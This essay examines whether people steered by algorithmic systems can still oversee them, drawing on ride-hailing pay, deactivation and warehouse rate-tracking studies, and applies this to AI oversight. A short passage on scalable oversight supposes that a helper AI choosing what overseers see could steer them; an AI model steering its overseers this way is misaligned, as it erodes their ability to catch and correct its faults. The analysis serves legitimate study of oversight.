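# Can People Oversee AI Systems That Are Steering Their Behaviour?

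## What oversight requires, and who oversees in these workplaces

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers increasingly rely on it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. The idea assumes that the overseer is somewhat separate from the system, but ride-hailing drivers and warehouse workers are not. Software assigns their tasks, monitors them, calculates their pay and can cut off their access to work, which researchers call algorithmic management. These workers are often the first people able to notice the software's mistakes.

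Suppose a driver ends a trip and the fare looks four dollars short. The app has a form for disputing it, but the driver does not know how the app calculated the fare, and the next trip request appears with a countdown before the form has loaded. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021) reviews US studies from 2015 and 2016 in which drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request, and the platforms withheld the fare and the destination. Another trip brings money now, while the dispute might bring four dollars next week, and the driver half suspects that people who complain a lot lose their accounts. The driver takes the trip, though nobody forbade checking the fare and the driver may intend to come back to it.

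*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence its operation or its effects. Steering here means any influence a system has on what a person notices, wants or does, whether designed or learned, open or hidden. The countdown and the missing destination are both examples. The term doesn't imply blame, since some steering improves human judgment. Sterz and colleagues cite experiments in which a model narrowed a person's options to a short list that very probably contained the right answer. On certain tasks, people choosing from the list were more accurate than people choosing from all the options.

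### Four conditions, and what weakens them

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person can do this effectively only if four conditions are all met to a degree that suits the context. The last column applies their scheme to algorithmic management by pairing the conditions with channels of steering.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Channel of steering that weakens it |
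|---|---|---|
| Power to change outcomes | An available action that really alters the system or its effects | Threat of dismissal |
| Access to the relevant facts | Enough knowledge to see the risk and to know what would reduce it | Opacity |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and follow it through | Gamification |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risks that the role exists to reduce | Incentives |

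On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. But a driver who lacks the facts or the power to act is not responsible for a fault that goes uncorrected, even if the company's terms of service leave it to drivers to report errors.

Incentives are the easiest channel to document. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, includes cases from public administration. The clearest is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and many passed notices through without a proper review. The EDPS treats this as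 a failure of intentions, because the staff did in theory have the power and the understanding to stop a bad notice. A driver's position differs because the driver wants the fare to be right. Incentives should therefore do less to discourage drivers from looking for underpayment than from looking for faults that affect somebody else, such as a passenger or another driver.

Overseers do not need perfect knowledge, but opacity can hide facts they do need. *The Gig Trap* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) studied seven US platforms and found that all but Amazon Flex calculated pay with opaque and frequently changing algorithms. A driver can easily tell that today's fare is lower than yesterday's for the same route. The drop is worth disputing only if it is an error, but the driver cannot tell an error from a new pricing rule or an ordinary swing in demand.

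The link between gamification and self-control is the weakest of the four. Gamification means the points, badges, streaks and rankings that an organisation adds to work to change behaviour. Sterz and colleagues' examples of losing self-control include seizures, drugs, severe lack of sleep, and a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it. A driver two trips short of a bonus is in none of these states and could stop at any time. But self-control also includes keeping one's attention on the task of checking, and a streak competes for that attention. Exhaustion is a more obvious threat. One Houston driver told Human Rights Watch about getting home at four or five in the morning after trying to earn another $50 or $60.

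Platform workers also face the threat of dismissal through deactivation, the closing of their accounts. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas; 65 were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, and 40 had experienced it at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said that the platform later cleared them. The sample was not random, so these shares cannot be generalised to other workers. Whether such fear removes power, strictly speaking, is debatable. Sterz and colleagues distinguish an option that is merely unattractive from a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work. Raising a dispute that might get a driver deactivated is an unattractive option but a real one. Human Rights Watch found that appeals on these platforms went to call-centre staff with little authority to reverse a deactivation, which is much closer to a pseudo-option. The EDPS counts fear of the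 consequences among the things that deprive people of the authority to override a system, and for practical purposes that seems right.

One feature can also undermine several conditions at once. A 15-second countdown leaves no time to learn the facts and very little time to act.

### Three roles, and their counterparts in AI

Most drivers and warehouse pickers (who fetch ordered goods from the shelves) are not formally overseers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure. No platform designates its drivers to oversee its pricing. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to hold two roles, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool, overrides a wrong reading and reports the pattern to the developers. A driver who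 compares fares with other drivers and complains does part of an overseer's job without the mandate or the training. Evidence about drivers is therefore more useful for judging whether steered people notice faults and speak up than for judging how a trained overseer would perform.

Managed workers check the system informally and usually out of self-interest. They can refuse a task, work around an instruction or complain, but they can rarely correct the decision. The nearest counterpart in AI is the ordinary user who spots a chatbot's false answer. Another is the paid rater, who compares a model's outputs so that developers can train it to produce what people rate highly. Raters, like drivers, see one piece of the system's behaviour at a time, but they are hired to judge it and drivers are not.

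A line manager or a company reviewer can correct a decision. In a warehouse this may be the shift supervisor, and on a platform the employee who handles appeals. For AI agents, the equivalent is the person who reviews an agent's work before it takes effect, such as an engineer who approves code the agent has written. The right to correct a decision can mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support, and advisers had the authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads, poor training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared questions from above.

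Drivers may soon have a stronger claim to a reviewer of this kind. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted a convention on platform work. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) says it covers platform workers whatever their employment status. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* says it calls for explanations and human review of significant automated decisions, including those about non-payment. The convention does not bind anyone yet. Member states must first ratify it and write it into their own law, as Garcia (2026) points out in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*. The Polish case suggests that a great deal will also depend on what the reviewers' managers let them do.

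Outside bodies include regulators, courts, unions and researchers who collect their own data. The counterpart for AI is the independent auditor. The system does not set outsiders' pay or tasks, so it cannot steer them in the most direct ways, but they often lack information and power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but encountered non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

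A person's position also determines which faults they can see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look at patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. They separate both from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. If an app underpays every trip in one district by three percent, no single trip will look wrong. A driver would need other drivers' records to find the fault, and a manager who handles appeals one by one might never find it.

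### How far a manager can intervene

Workplaces differ in how much room they leave for the manager's role. Wood's 2021 review offers a scale, which the sociologist adapted from the engineering classification of self-driving cars. At the bottom are tools that only assist managers or automate some of their functions. Algorithmic management proper begins where software directs, evaluates and disciplines workers all at once, and from there Wood distinguishes three levels:

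- At the conditional level, the system asks human managers to intervene at certain moments and needs their response in order to function.
- At the high level, the system runs without any such response, though managers can still review and overrule it.
- At the full level, managers could not intervene even if they wanted to.

Wood places warehouses closest to conditional automation and, more tentatively, ride-hailing and food delivery platforms closest to high automation. Full automation was an ideal type with no real example. Three years later, the overview *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2024) still describes most known systems as conditional and ride-hailing as a rare case of high automation.

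The law is one reason the top level stays empty. Under European data protection rules, which the UK also adopted, people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Regulators have said a reviewer who routinely applies the system's recommendation does not count as human involvement. Companies therefore have a motive to show that a person was involved. When UK drivers sued Uber over what they called automated firing, the company said human staff had reviewed the deactivations.

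The scale measures whether a manager can intervene, not how well the manager oversees, so a conditional system is not necessarily better supervised than a high one. Wood quotes a study of Amazon's British warehouses in which management "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". The system needs a supervisor in that position, who acts dozens of times a day but always at the system's prompt and with its figures. An appeals reviewer at a ride-hailing company rarely acts, but might in principle look at a case afresh.

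### Work games

People who can object may not want to. The best-known account of how this happens is decades older than the apps. In 1974 the sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in a Chicago factory and stayed for ten months. Industrial sociologists had long asked why workers did not work harder, but in *Manufacturing Consent*, first published in 1979, Burawoy (1982) asked why they worked as hard as they did.

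The factory paid by the piece. Operators earned extra money for output above a set rate, which counted as 100 percent, and they had made a contest out of beating it. In *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, Minotakis (2026) describes how each operator had a personal target that depended on the job, the machine and experience. Some were content with 125 percent, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140, the ceiling that everyone recognised. Hitting the target was called "making out", and foremen helped operators do it. Operators pressured colleagues who went over the ceiling, and they sometimes quarrelled over the machines that made the target easier to hit.

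Money does not fully explain the effort. In the interview *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (Social Science Bites, 2016), Burawoy recalled that the factory guaranteed a minimum wage no matter how little a person produced. When he went round the shop floor asking people why they were working so hard, they became furious, because they did not believe that they were. Burawoy concluded that the work game, a contest that workers make for themselves out of the job, sustained the arrangement. It relieved the boredom, gave operators a sense of achievement, and gave them and their managers a common interest in keeping the game going. Management got its output without forcing anybody. Burawoy called this willing cooperation, produced by the way the work is organised, manufactured consent.

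The operators in this account knew the rates closely and held back output when they thought a rate was untenable, sometimes with the foreman's help. But they had stopped asking whether the piece-rate system was a fair way to pay them. If the same thing happens with apps, drivers will probably be quicker to notice a missing bonus than to question the bonus scheme.

There are good reasons to be careful with that inference. Everyone could see the factory's rates, whereas food delivery riders, as Minotakis notes, have to guess at the rules, and sudden changes in pay can turn the guessing into anger. Wood objects to equating gamification, which companies design, with work games, which workers invent. Burawoy's theory of consent also presupposed secure jobs. Burawoy himself said in an interview with Varela (*Manufacturing Consent*, 2019) that such consent belonged to a sector with strong unions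 and had more or less disappeared in the 1980s, soon after he described it.

In the early 1980s, Burawoy worked in a Hungarian machine shop with similar machines and a similar piece rate to those in his earlier fieldwork, but no guaranteed minimum. He told Social Science Bites that people there worked even harder. American platform workers, whom the companies class as independent contractors, generally have no minimum wage either. When a driver chases one more bonus at three in the morning, it is hard for an outsider to tell how much the driver is motivated by the game and how much by the need to pay rent.

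### Scalable oversight and the four views

With AI, unlike in the machine shop, the overseer may be unable to judge the work at all. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check unaided. A typical method gives the overseer a second AI system that looks for errors, or has two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Overseers will probably need some such help. Gaube and colleagues think real-time human oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact. But a system that selects what the overseer looks at can also steer the overseer, so these methods can restore access to the facts only as far as the helper is reliable.

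People disagree about whether oversight can survive steering. Some argue that steered people stop checking, because the system gradually changes what they attend to and care about. Others argue that steered people keep finding faults and pushing back, often with some ingenuity. A third group puts little trust in the steered person either way and wants the checks to come from outside the system, with evidence that the system does not produce or select. A fourth group wants to change the AI itself, and argues that developers can build AI that does not steer its overseers. The first two groups disagree about how people behave, which fieldwork in cars and warehouses can help settle. The other two groups propose what to do, and a person could accept both proposals.

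## How ride-hailing apps steer drivers

Ride-hailing drivers decide when to log in, so companies such as Uber and Lyft cannot simply order them to be in a certain place at a certain time. The apps steer drivers mainly by changing how much each choice pays and how much drivers know when making it. Some of this is ordinary business, since passengers want a car within minutes and drivers need a reason to go where the passengers are. When Human Rights Watch asked Uber and Lyft in October 2022 which factors their pay calculations use, both declined to say. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from drivers, company policies and trip records.

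### From the surge map to logging off

At the start of a shift, the driver sees a map that highlights areas where trips currently pay more, which Uber calls surges. The map does not show how long a surge will last or how many other drivers are heading for it. Drivers travel to surges at their own expense, and since 2016 they have reported arriving to find the surge gone or smaller than the app had shown. One Houston driver told Human Rights Watch that the people behind the map were "like puppet masters". A driver who finds the surge gone cannot tell whether the higher pay attracted enough drivers to end the shortage, the forecast was wrong, or the map was designed to move cars around cheaply.

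Ride-hailing apps also pay bonuses based on trip counts. Uber's version, Quest, pays a lump sum for completing a set number of trips by a deadline. One San Francisco driver could choose $150 for 50 trips in four days, $205 for 60 or $270 for 70. The first option pays $3 a trip, but going from 60 to 70 adds $6.50 for each extra trip. A driver who chooses the top option and completes only 69 trips gets none of the $270. Drivers do not know how many trips the app will offer before the deadline, or how far away the pick-ups will be. A driver in Orange County described accepting pick-ups up to 20 minutes away because the deadline was close.

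A bonus can also disguise low pay. Human Rights Watch examined the records of a courier in Portland, Oregon, who was working towards a $600 sign-up bonus from the delivery company DoorDash. After vehicle costs, the courier made $14.04 an hour with the bonus, four cents above the local minimum wage, and $8.50 without it. The courier had taken many orders that lost money, including a 60-mile round trip for $10. The courier blamed a lack of knowledge for this, but had also begun to realise that being selective about orders would put the bonus out of reach. Bonuses can also discourage drivers from using the powers they have. One respondent to Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023), a survey of California drivers, recalled a passenger swearing at them: "I couldn't cancel the ride because I was trying to get the bonus." Still, some drivers depend on bonuses. One in Houston said driving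 for Uber would make no financial sense without Quests.

When the app offers a trip, a timer starts. In early US studies, it lasted about 15 seconds, but Mehmet, a London driver of almost nine years, says it is now six or seven. His account is in Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a set of interviews for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, which wants the government to end dynamic pay. Offers now tend to show more than they used to, including the pay and the destination, but another London driver, Khurram, said that Uber often withheld extra stops until after the driver had accepted. Before the timer runs out, the driver has to estimate the time to the pick-up, the traffic and the fuel. A third driver, Vladimir, does these sums for every offer and accepts about 18 percent of offers. He thinks new drivers, who have not yet learned to do the sums, earn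 less than the minimum wage.

The app also records which jobs each driver accepts and refuses. According to its privacy notice, Uber matches drivers with passengers partly by how likely the driver is to accept, based on past behaviour. Drivers don't know how another refusal will affect their next offer, so they guess. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) audited Uber's pay in the UK together with drivers. One driver described refusing two jobs, noticing a quiet spell, wondering if the system was ignoring them and deciding to accept the next job "whether it suits me or not". A food courier in the TUC interviews had the opposite worry, that anyone who keeps accepting £3 will keep being offered £3. The two theories call for opposite responses to a bad offer, and testing either one costs the driver money.

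Columbia University researchers quoted by Human Rights Watch have warned that this kind of matching could learn the lowest rate each worker will take. These accounts do not establish that Uber's system does this. The penalty for cancelling a trip after accepting it is clearer, since drivers on some platforms can lose access to their accounts if they cancel too often.

After each trip, the passenger rates the driver out of five. Drivers know their average rating but not always how low it can fall before they risk deactivation. Rideshare Drivers United puts that threshold at around 4.6. The deactivated Uber drivers in its survey reported latest ratings that averaged 4.8, so even drivers with nearly perfect scores can be deactivated. Only a tenth of the drivers who were given a reason were told it was a low rating, and complaints were a more common reason. Ratings and complaints both give drivers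 a reason to keep passengers happy, which can mean putting up with rudeness or avoiding awkward questions.

Good scores also earn badges. For two hours a day, Uber drivers with "Platinum" or "Diamond" status can choose the area where they start and finish rides. They get very little information about demand there, so they may wait a long time for a ride request. Human Rights Watch earlier found that Lyft's equivalent could match drivers with rides in the opposite direction from where they wanted to go. The badge gives drivers a reason to protect their scores, even if they cannot tell how useful it is.

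In 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber was using techniques from game design to keep drivers on the app longer. Drivers who tried to log off got an alert that they were very close to an earnings target. The app also sent drivers their next trip before the current one had ended, much as a streaming service starts the next episode. Drivers could always decline and go home, but the alert showed them the target without the fuel and time it would take to reach it.

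### Income targets and the habit of carrying on

An alert about an earnings target should work best on people who already set themselves targets. Many of the workers Human Rights Watch interviewed aimed to earn a set amount each day or week, and company data suggest that this is common. Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri used a large dataset from a US ride-hailing platform to model whether drivers work and for how long, allowing for the fact that those who choose to work are not a random sample of all drivers. Higher pay made drivers more likely to work and made them work longer, as standard economics predicts. But the more drivers had already earned, the less they went on to work, which is consistent with aiming for a target.

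They also found that drivers who had worked longer recently were more likely to keep working, a pattern they call inertia. One might expect tiredness to have the opposite effect.

Drivers' daily income targets are a problem for a company that wants cars on the road, because a driver who has a good morning may stop at lunchtime. A bonus paid only on the last required trip avoids this problem, and a message suggesting a slightly higher target may too. *The Incentive Game Under Target Effects in Ridesharing* models this as a game in which the platform sets its bonus first and drivers with daily targets then respond. It finds evidence of such targets in a leading platform's data and studies which bonuses would serve the platform's capacity and profit. So there is a published theory of how to use drivers' targets, whether or not any company follows it.

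It is unsettled how widely drivers decide when to stop based on what they have earned. Trip data from the Chinese platform Didi fit better with drivers deciding based on the hours they have worked and the money they could still make. It is also hard to tell why a driver keeps going, since they might be responding to the app's prompts but might equally need the money for rent. Trip records show when drivers stopped, but not whether they checked their pay first.

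Targets may also explain why a driver would work more after a pay cut. Vladimir, who now works seven days a week, told Sharp that "I always compensated the cuts from Uber with more time". A driver who needs a fixed sum has to make more trips when each trip pays less. A company could then cut pay and lose fewer hours of driving than it would if drivers responded only to the rate.

### Dynamic pricing and the hidden fare

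In its early years in the UK, Uber set fares by distance and duration and kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. Vladimir could use a spreadsheet to calculate exactly what a trip should pay from its miles and minutes. According to Binns and colleagues, this arrangement ended in early 2023, when Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. By that summer, dynamic pricing covered the whole country.

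Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Both depend on the pick-up and drop-off points, the time, the probability that somebody will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber's take rate, the share of the fare it keeps, therefore changes from trip to trip. Drivers cannot work it out because the app does not show them the fare and Uber bars them from asking passengers. Before the ban, one driver learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Few drivers might ask even without a ban. One driver, Mehmet, seldom does because the question makes customers uncomfortable just before they give a rating.

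Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing drivers their average take rate for the week. Uber says that very high take rates average out over a week and that the overall rate has been stable for years. Binns and colleagues did find that drivers' mean share had stayed at 75 percent, but an average doesn't show how Uber split any particular fare. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and the driver gets all of it, while another pays £30 and the driver gets £20. The average take rate is 25 percent, just as under the old rule, although Uber took nothing from the first fare and a third of the second. Uber also subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees in calculating the weekly figure, so drivers would struggle to reproduce it from their own records.

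Dynamic pricing also makes errors harder to identify, since drivers no longer have a known formula to check a payment against. They can still check whether the payment matches the offer they accepted, but this doesn't always help. Zara, a driver in the Midlands, told Sharp that the payment was sometimes lower than the offer. When she queried this, support staff asked for pictures to prove the original price. Vladimir does send screenshots, and says the reply is always that the fare "matches the time and distance". When Mehmet takes a longer motorway route so that a passenger can catch a flight, Uber does not pay for the extra miles, and complaints end with a promise to pass the matter to a specialist team. These are the drivers' own accounts, from a union body that is running a campaign, but they describe similar outcomes to the disputes.

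*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) gives a philosophical reason to care about this, arguing that a choice is free only if the person can reasonably foresee its consequences. Its example is a diner who orders the healthiest dish on the menu but always gets something else, apparently at random, and so cannot eat healthily despite having a full menu. Driving was never fully predictable, and the article does not say how much foresight is enough. Some of the unpredictability may also fade, since Binns and colleagues could predict pay well once they trained their statistical models on trips made after the change. But the argument applies to oversight too, because a person can notice that a system has gone wrong only if they have some idea of what it would have done had it worked properly.

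The TUC interviews suggest what it is like to work without that. Mehmet has been offered £6 or £7 for a journey that could once have paid £15, and no longer aims to earn a particular amount: "Now I am leaving it to fate." Khurram works twelve hours a day instead of ten and sleeps at least two hours less. Zara avoids night shifts for safety, which rules out many of the best-paid hours, and on some days she brings in only £60 to £80. Sharp's interviewees do not represent all drivers, and a union report on the harms of dynamic pay is unlikely to include drivers who like it.

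Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*, reports that the non-profit Worker Info Exchange International has filed a case in Amsterdam for drivers in seven European countries. The non-profit alleges that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating work make automated decisions that significantly affect drivers and breach their data protection rights.

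### What drivers know about their pay and dismissals

Surveys give a wider view than interviews, although the best one on pay covers platform workers in general. In that survey, of a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2021, the Pew Research Center found that more than half of platform workers had a poor understanding of how the companies determine their pay. Human Rights Watch cites that figure alongside its own survey of drivers and delivery workers in Texas, which is more informative about dismissals. Of the 40 respondents who had been deactivated, a third said they got no explanation, and over a third could not work out how to appeal.

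The survey's results depend partly on how Human Rights Watch found its respondents. Its partner, the drivers' association Rideshare Drivers United, hired a platform worker in each of three cities to recruit others, online and in places such as restaurants and airport waiting areas. The questionnaire was opened by 1,028 people, but only 127 responses remained after the researchers removed ineligible, fraudulent and outlying ones. Percentages based on 40 people are imprecise however they were recruited.

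For the larger California survey, Rideshare Drivers United and the civil rights group Asian Law Caucus questioned 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers between April and July 2022. Two-thirds had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently, and 30 percent of those said the company gave no reason. Among deactivated Uber drivers, 40 percent said they did not get enough information on how to appeal, compared with 16 percent at Lyft. Only 10 percent at each company reported a successful appeal. Several said they had offered dashcam footage that the company did not want.

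The association sent the questionnaire to its members and their networks and advertised it on Facebook. It acknowledges that drivers with a deactivation to report may have been more likely to respond, so the two-thirds figure probably overstates how common deactivation is. The share who got no explanation is less affected by this bias because it covers only drivers who had been deactivated, although the angriest of them may still have been the most likely to reply. The Texas figure is similar, at a third, but it adds only limited support because the same association recruited the Texas respondents and helped write their questionnaire.

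### When does checking pay?

Even a driver who understands the system may have good reason not to check it. Take an invented example. A driver is three trips short of a £60 bonus, with the deadline approaching, and suspects that the last trip paid £8 too little. Checking is worth the trouble only if

(chance of an error) × (amount) × (chance a complaint succeeds) > cost of the time, including the bonus put at risk.

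Suppose the driver thinks an error is 60 percent likely and that a complaint about it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. The expected gain from complaining is 0.6 × £8 × 0.5, or £2.40. The complaint takes six minutes, which cost £1.50 at £15 an hour, so the driver should complain. But if those six minutes also raise the chance of missing the bonus by five percentage points, they cost another £3. The total cost is then £4.50, and the driver should take the next trip instead.

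No driver calculates this sum while driving, but it shows how many ways an app can change the answer. Each row below changes one term and keeps the others the same.

| Term | Driver's estimate | A change that discourages checking | A change that encourages checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 60% | Hiding the pay formula, so that suspicion drops to 20% (gain falls to £0.80) | Showing a calculation that confirms the error (gain rises to £4.00) |
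| Amount | £8 | Spreading the same loss over ten trips (gain falls to £0.24 per trip) | Letting the driver dispute three such trips at once (gain rises to £7.20) |
| Chance a complaint succeeds | 50% | Stock replies that cut it to 10% (gain falls to £0.48) | A reviewer with real authority, who raises it to 90% (gain rises to £4.32) |
| Cost of the time | £1.50 | A form that takes 20 minutes (cost rises to £5.00) | A form that takes one minute (cost falls to £0.25) |
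| Bonus at risk | £3.00 | A bonus of £100 (cost rises to £5.00) | Pausing the deadline during a dispute (cost falls to zero) |

Pausing the deadline would by itself make the complaint worthwhile. If the app only showed the calculation, a driver who was certain of the error would still stand to gain just £4.00 by complaining, at a cost of £4.50. Transparency may therefore achieve little while a bonus is at stake.

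The driver could collect the bonus first and complain afterwards. The £3 would then no longer count against checking, which would be worthwhile again, so a bonus may only postpone complaints. Whether the driver does complain later depends on whether the form is still open, they kept a record of the offer, no other bonus has started, and they are willing to do six minutes of paperwork at the end of a twelve-hour day.

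Fear of deactivation can also deter drivers from complaining. If a driver believes, rightly or wrongly, that a complaint has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a deactivation that would cost them £2,000, the expected cost of complaining rises by £2. Complaining is then no longer worthwhile, even without the bonus.

The sum also includes only the driver's own £8 loss. If the same fault costs a thousand drivers £8 each, they lose £8,000 in total, but each may still be right to take the next trip.

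## How warehouse systems steer workers and their managers

A ride-hailing driver who disputes a fare usually has to deal with a support centre. A warehouse worker can talk to a manager a few aisles away, who can look up the worker's record in the software and often change it. This gives the manager real power as an overseer, but the company judges managers by the same data.

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, studied this arrangement at Amazon's fulfilment centres, the large warehouses where staff store, fetch and pack orders. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities run by workers, at first for two or three hours a week and later for at least twenty hours a week during two intensive periods. Cheon also interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 centres in 12 US states. None was a manager. The researchers had no access to the buildings. A partnership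 with Amazon might have got them in, but they thought it would have constrained their results.

Many workers turned down an interview. Some did not believe Cheon was independent of Amazon, and others cited non-disclosure agreements or said they had no energy to talk. Those who agreed were mostly in their twenties and already discussed the warehouses online, so they probably understand the tracking system better than most of their colleagues and may dislike it more. The study is better evidence of what can happen in these warehouses than of how often it happens.

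### How scans become a rate

At the start of a shift, workers scan the barcode on their badge to log in to a handheld scanner or a workstation. Shelves, containers and goods have barcodes too. To store an item, a worker scans the item and then its storage location, and the system records who handled what, where and when. A worker's rate is the number of tasks they complete in an hour. According to the online discussions, newly hired pickers have to handle more than 200 items an hour, or more than one every 18 seconds. In peak season the figure is 420, or one about every eight and a half seconds.

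Workers who don't "make rate" risk discipline and eventually dismissal. One interviewee said managers would count even 99.6 percent of the target as underperformance unless they accepted the worker's excuse. Screens at the workstations display the current rate throughout the shift. Another interviewee disliked seeing the number all day because it put pressure on them, fluctuated constantly and was not very accurate.

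Warehouse workers know the number they need to reach, whereas Uber drivers have to guess what the app will reward. At first, though, warehouse workers often do not know how the system calculates that number. Managers told one new worker a rate in the first week, and the worker wondered how they could know it. The work is fast and most workstations are isolated, so workers seldom swap advice in person and learn about the system mainly from online forums.

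Once workers understand how the rate is measured, they can point to specific faults. When a conveyor stops, the missed targets still count against the person waiting for it. The measure also makes little allowance for large, awkward items. One interviewee said the rate includes the 15-minute break, so workers have to make up the lost time. Suppose a target of 200 items an hour covers a four-hour stretch with one such break. The picker then has to handle 800 items in three and three-quarter hours, or about 213 an hour.

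### Time off task and work without scans

If too long passes between two scans, the system records the gap as time off task. *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023), a survey of Amazon warehouse workers, reports that the company now calls this idle time. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees disagreed about the thresholds. Some said that a gap of two or three minutes was enough to attract attention. Another said three to five minutes, and that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant dismissal. The rules may differ between warehouses, or some workers may be repeating guesses from the forums.

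A manager can learn little from the gap alone. The worker may have been in the bathroom, or the scanner may have logged the worker out in the middle of a task, which the worker then has to spend several minutes explaining to get the record corrected. The system once recorded an hour of one interviewee's work as a break.

Some warehouse jobs involve no scanning. Workers call these "indirect" roles, and they include restocking workstations, clearing away empty containers and training new staff. The system registers this work only if somebody enters a code by hand. One interviewee who trained others had to enter the code because the computer would otherwise show "I'm doing nothing". Elsewhere, managers entered the codes. One picker had assumed that the computer tracked everything, and learned otherwise only after moving to a job carrying containers, when managers stopped scanning the picker's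 badge.

This matters for oversight because workers also record no scans while they are noticing and reporting a fault. A picker who stops to report a jammed conveyor falls behind the required rate and may have to explain the gap afterwards. How much drivers lose by checking depends on which trips or bonuses they might miss, but a warehouse system counts the checking itself as idle time unless a manager decides otherwise.

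### Managers who excuse and edit records

When the system flags a gap, the manager asks the worker what happened, which one interviewee called "bridging dead time". If the manager accepts the explanation, the matter ends there or the manager corrects the record. If not, the worker may get a warning. One worker, asked to account for 20 minutes of inactivity, said managers sometimes believed the explanation and sometimes wrongly blamed the worker. The interviewee whose work had appeared as a break thought the record was easy to correct because of a good relationship with management, and that other people might have had trouble.

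Cheon and Erickson call the manager in this role a "context prober", someone who checks whether an odd figure has an innocent explanation. The interviewees said managers had a great deal of discretion and were harder to predict than the software. Some media theorists had expected managers in such warehouses to lose their discretion because companies would trust the data more.

Amazon has described a more automatic process. In 2018 it told the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, that its production system generated all productivity warnings and dismissal notices "automatically with no input from supervisors". This statement and the interviews could both be accurate if managers influence the records the system uses to issue notices, or Amazon may have changed its practice by the time Cheon spoke to workers.

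Managers also have figures to protect, such as throughput per hour, which is the total volume of goods handled divided by the hours worked. One interviewee said that managers often "hide hours in the system" so that a poor figure does not reflect badly on them. The interviewee had seen how easily managers could open and edit an employee's activity record.

Suppose a team of ten works a ten-hour shift and handles 18,000 items, or 180 per labour hour. If the manager reclassifies ten of the 100 labour hours as work that the measure excludes, throughput rises to 200, although the team has handled no more items. The edit might be honest, because a conveyor was down for an hour, or it might hide an hour in which the manager had too many people in the wrong place. The throughput figure would be the same either way, so anyone more senior who wanted to know the reason would have to ask the person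 who made the edit.

The warehouse manager is the clearest example of an overseer whose own performance is judged by the measure they oversee. Robodebt's staff also had targets that discouraged careful checking, but they let bad notices through, whereas a warehouse manager can alter the evidence. Of the four conditions of oversight, the manager has the power to act and access to many of the facts, but the weak point is their intentions. Giving them more power over the record would not help and might make things worse.

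Managers and workers sometimes share an interest. When a broken scanner creates a false gap, both may want to remove it. Removing it is fair to that worker but doesn't fix the scanner, which can keep creating false gaps for others. If managers correct such errors one at a time, the engineers responsible for the system may never learn how common the errors are.

All of this comes from workers' accounts. Only one interviewee described managers hiding hours, and no manager had the chance to reply. Another said some managers used the tracking to give people a hard time, but blamed the managers rather than the technology. Company records could show how common either practice is, and outsiders can sometimes obtain them. Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, reports on internal documents about worker tracking that a Canadian labour board obtained from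 Amazon.

The figures can also change how well-meaning people supervise. Two interviewees who had helped run parts of a warehouse said they had begun to see colleagues as numbers. One worked with records showing, for example, that people picking in a certain aisle were 10 percent slower, and stopped caring who those people were. The other tried to give pickers a varied day, but when volumes were high would send someone to pick for ten hours and forget even to say hello. Neither described any dishonesty; both were watching rates on a screen and trying to meet a target.

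Amazon seems to be aware of this. Its regular staff surveys ask workers whether their manager treats them "more like a number than a person". Cheon and Erickson take the question as a sign that the experience is nearly universal. That goes too far, because companies also ask about problems they hope are rare.

Amazon managers reportedly push back against staffing software. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) summarises a Business Insider investigation into a system that recommends how many people to assign to each area. Managers repeatedly overrode it, especially when they thought it would leave their own area short of staff. They found loopholes for adding hours, and some asked their superiors to switch the staffing controls off. They said the system did not account well for context and could pull people away from urgent work. Amazon concluded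 that the software could not deliver the expected benefits if managers ignored it.

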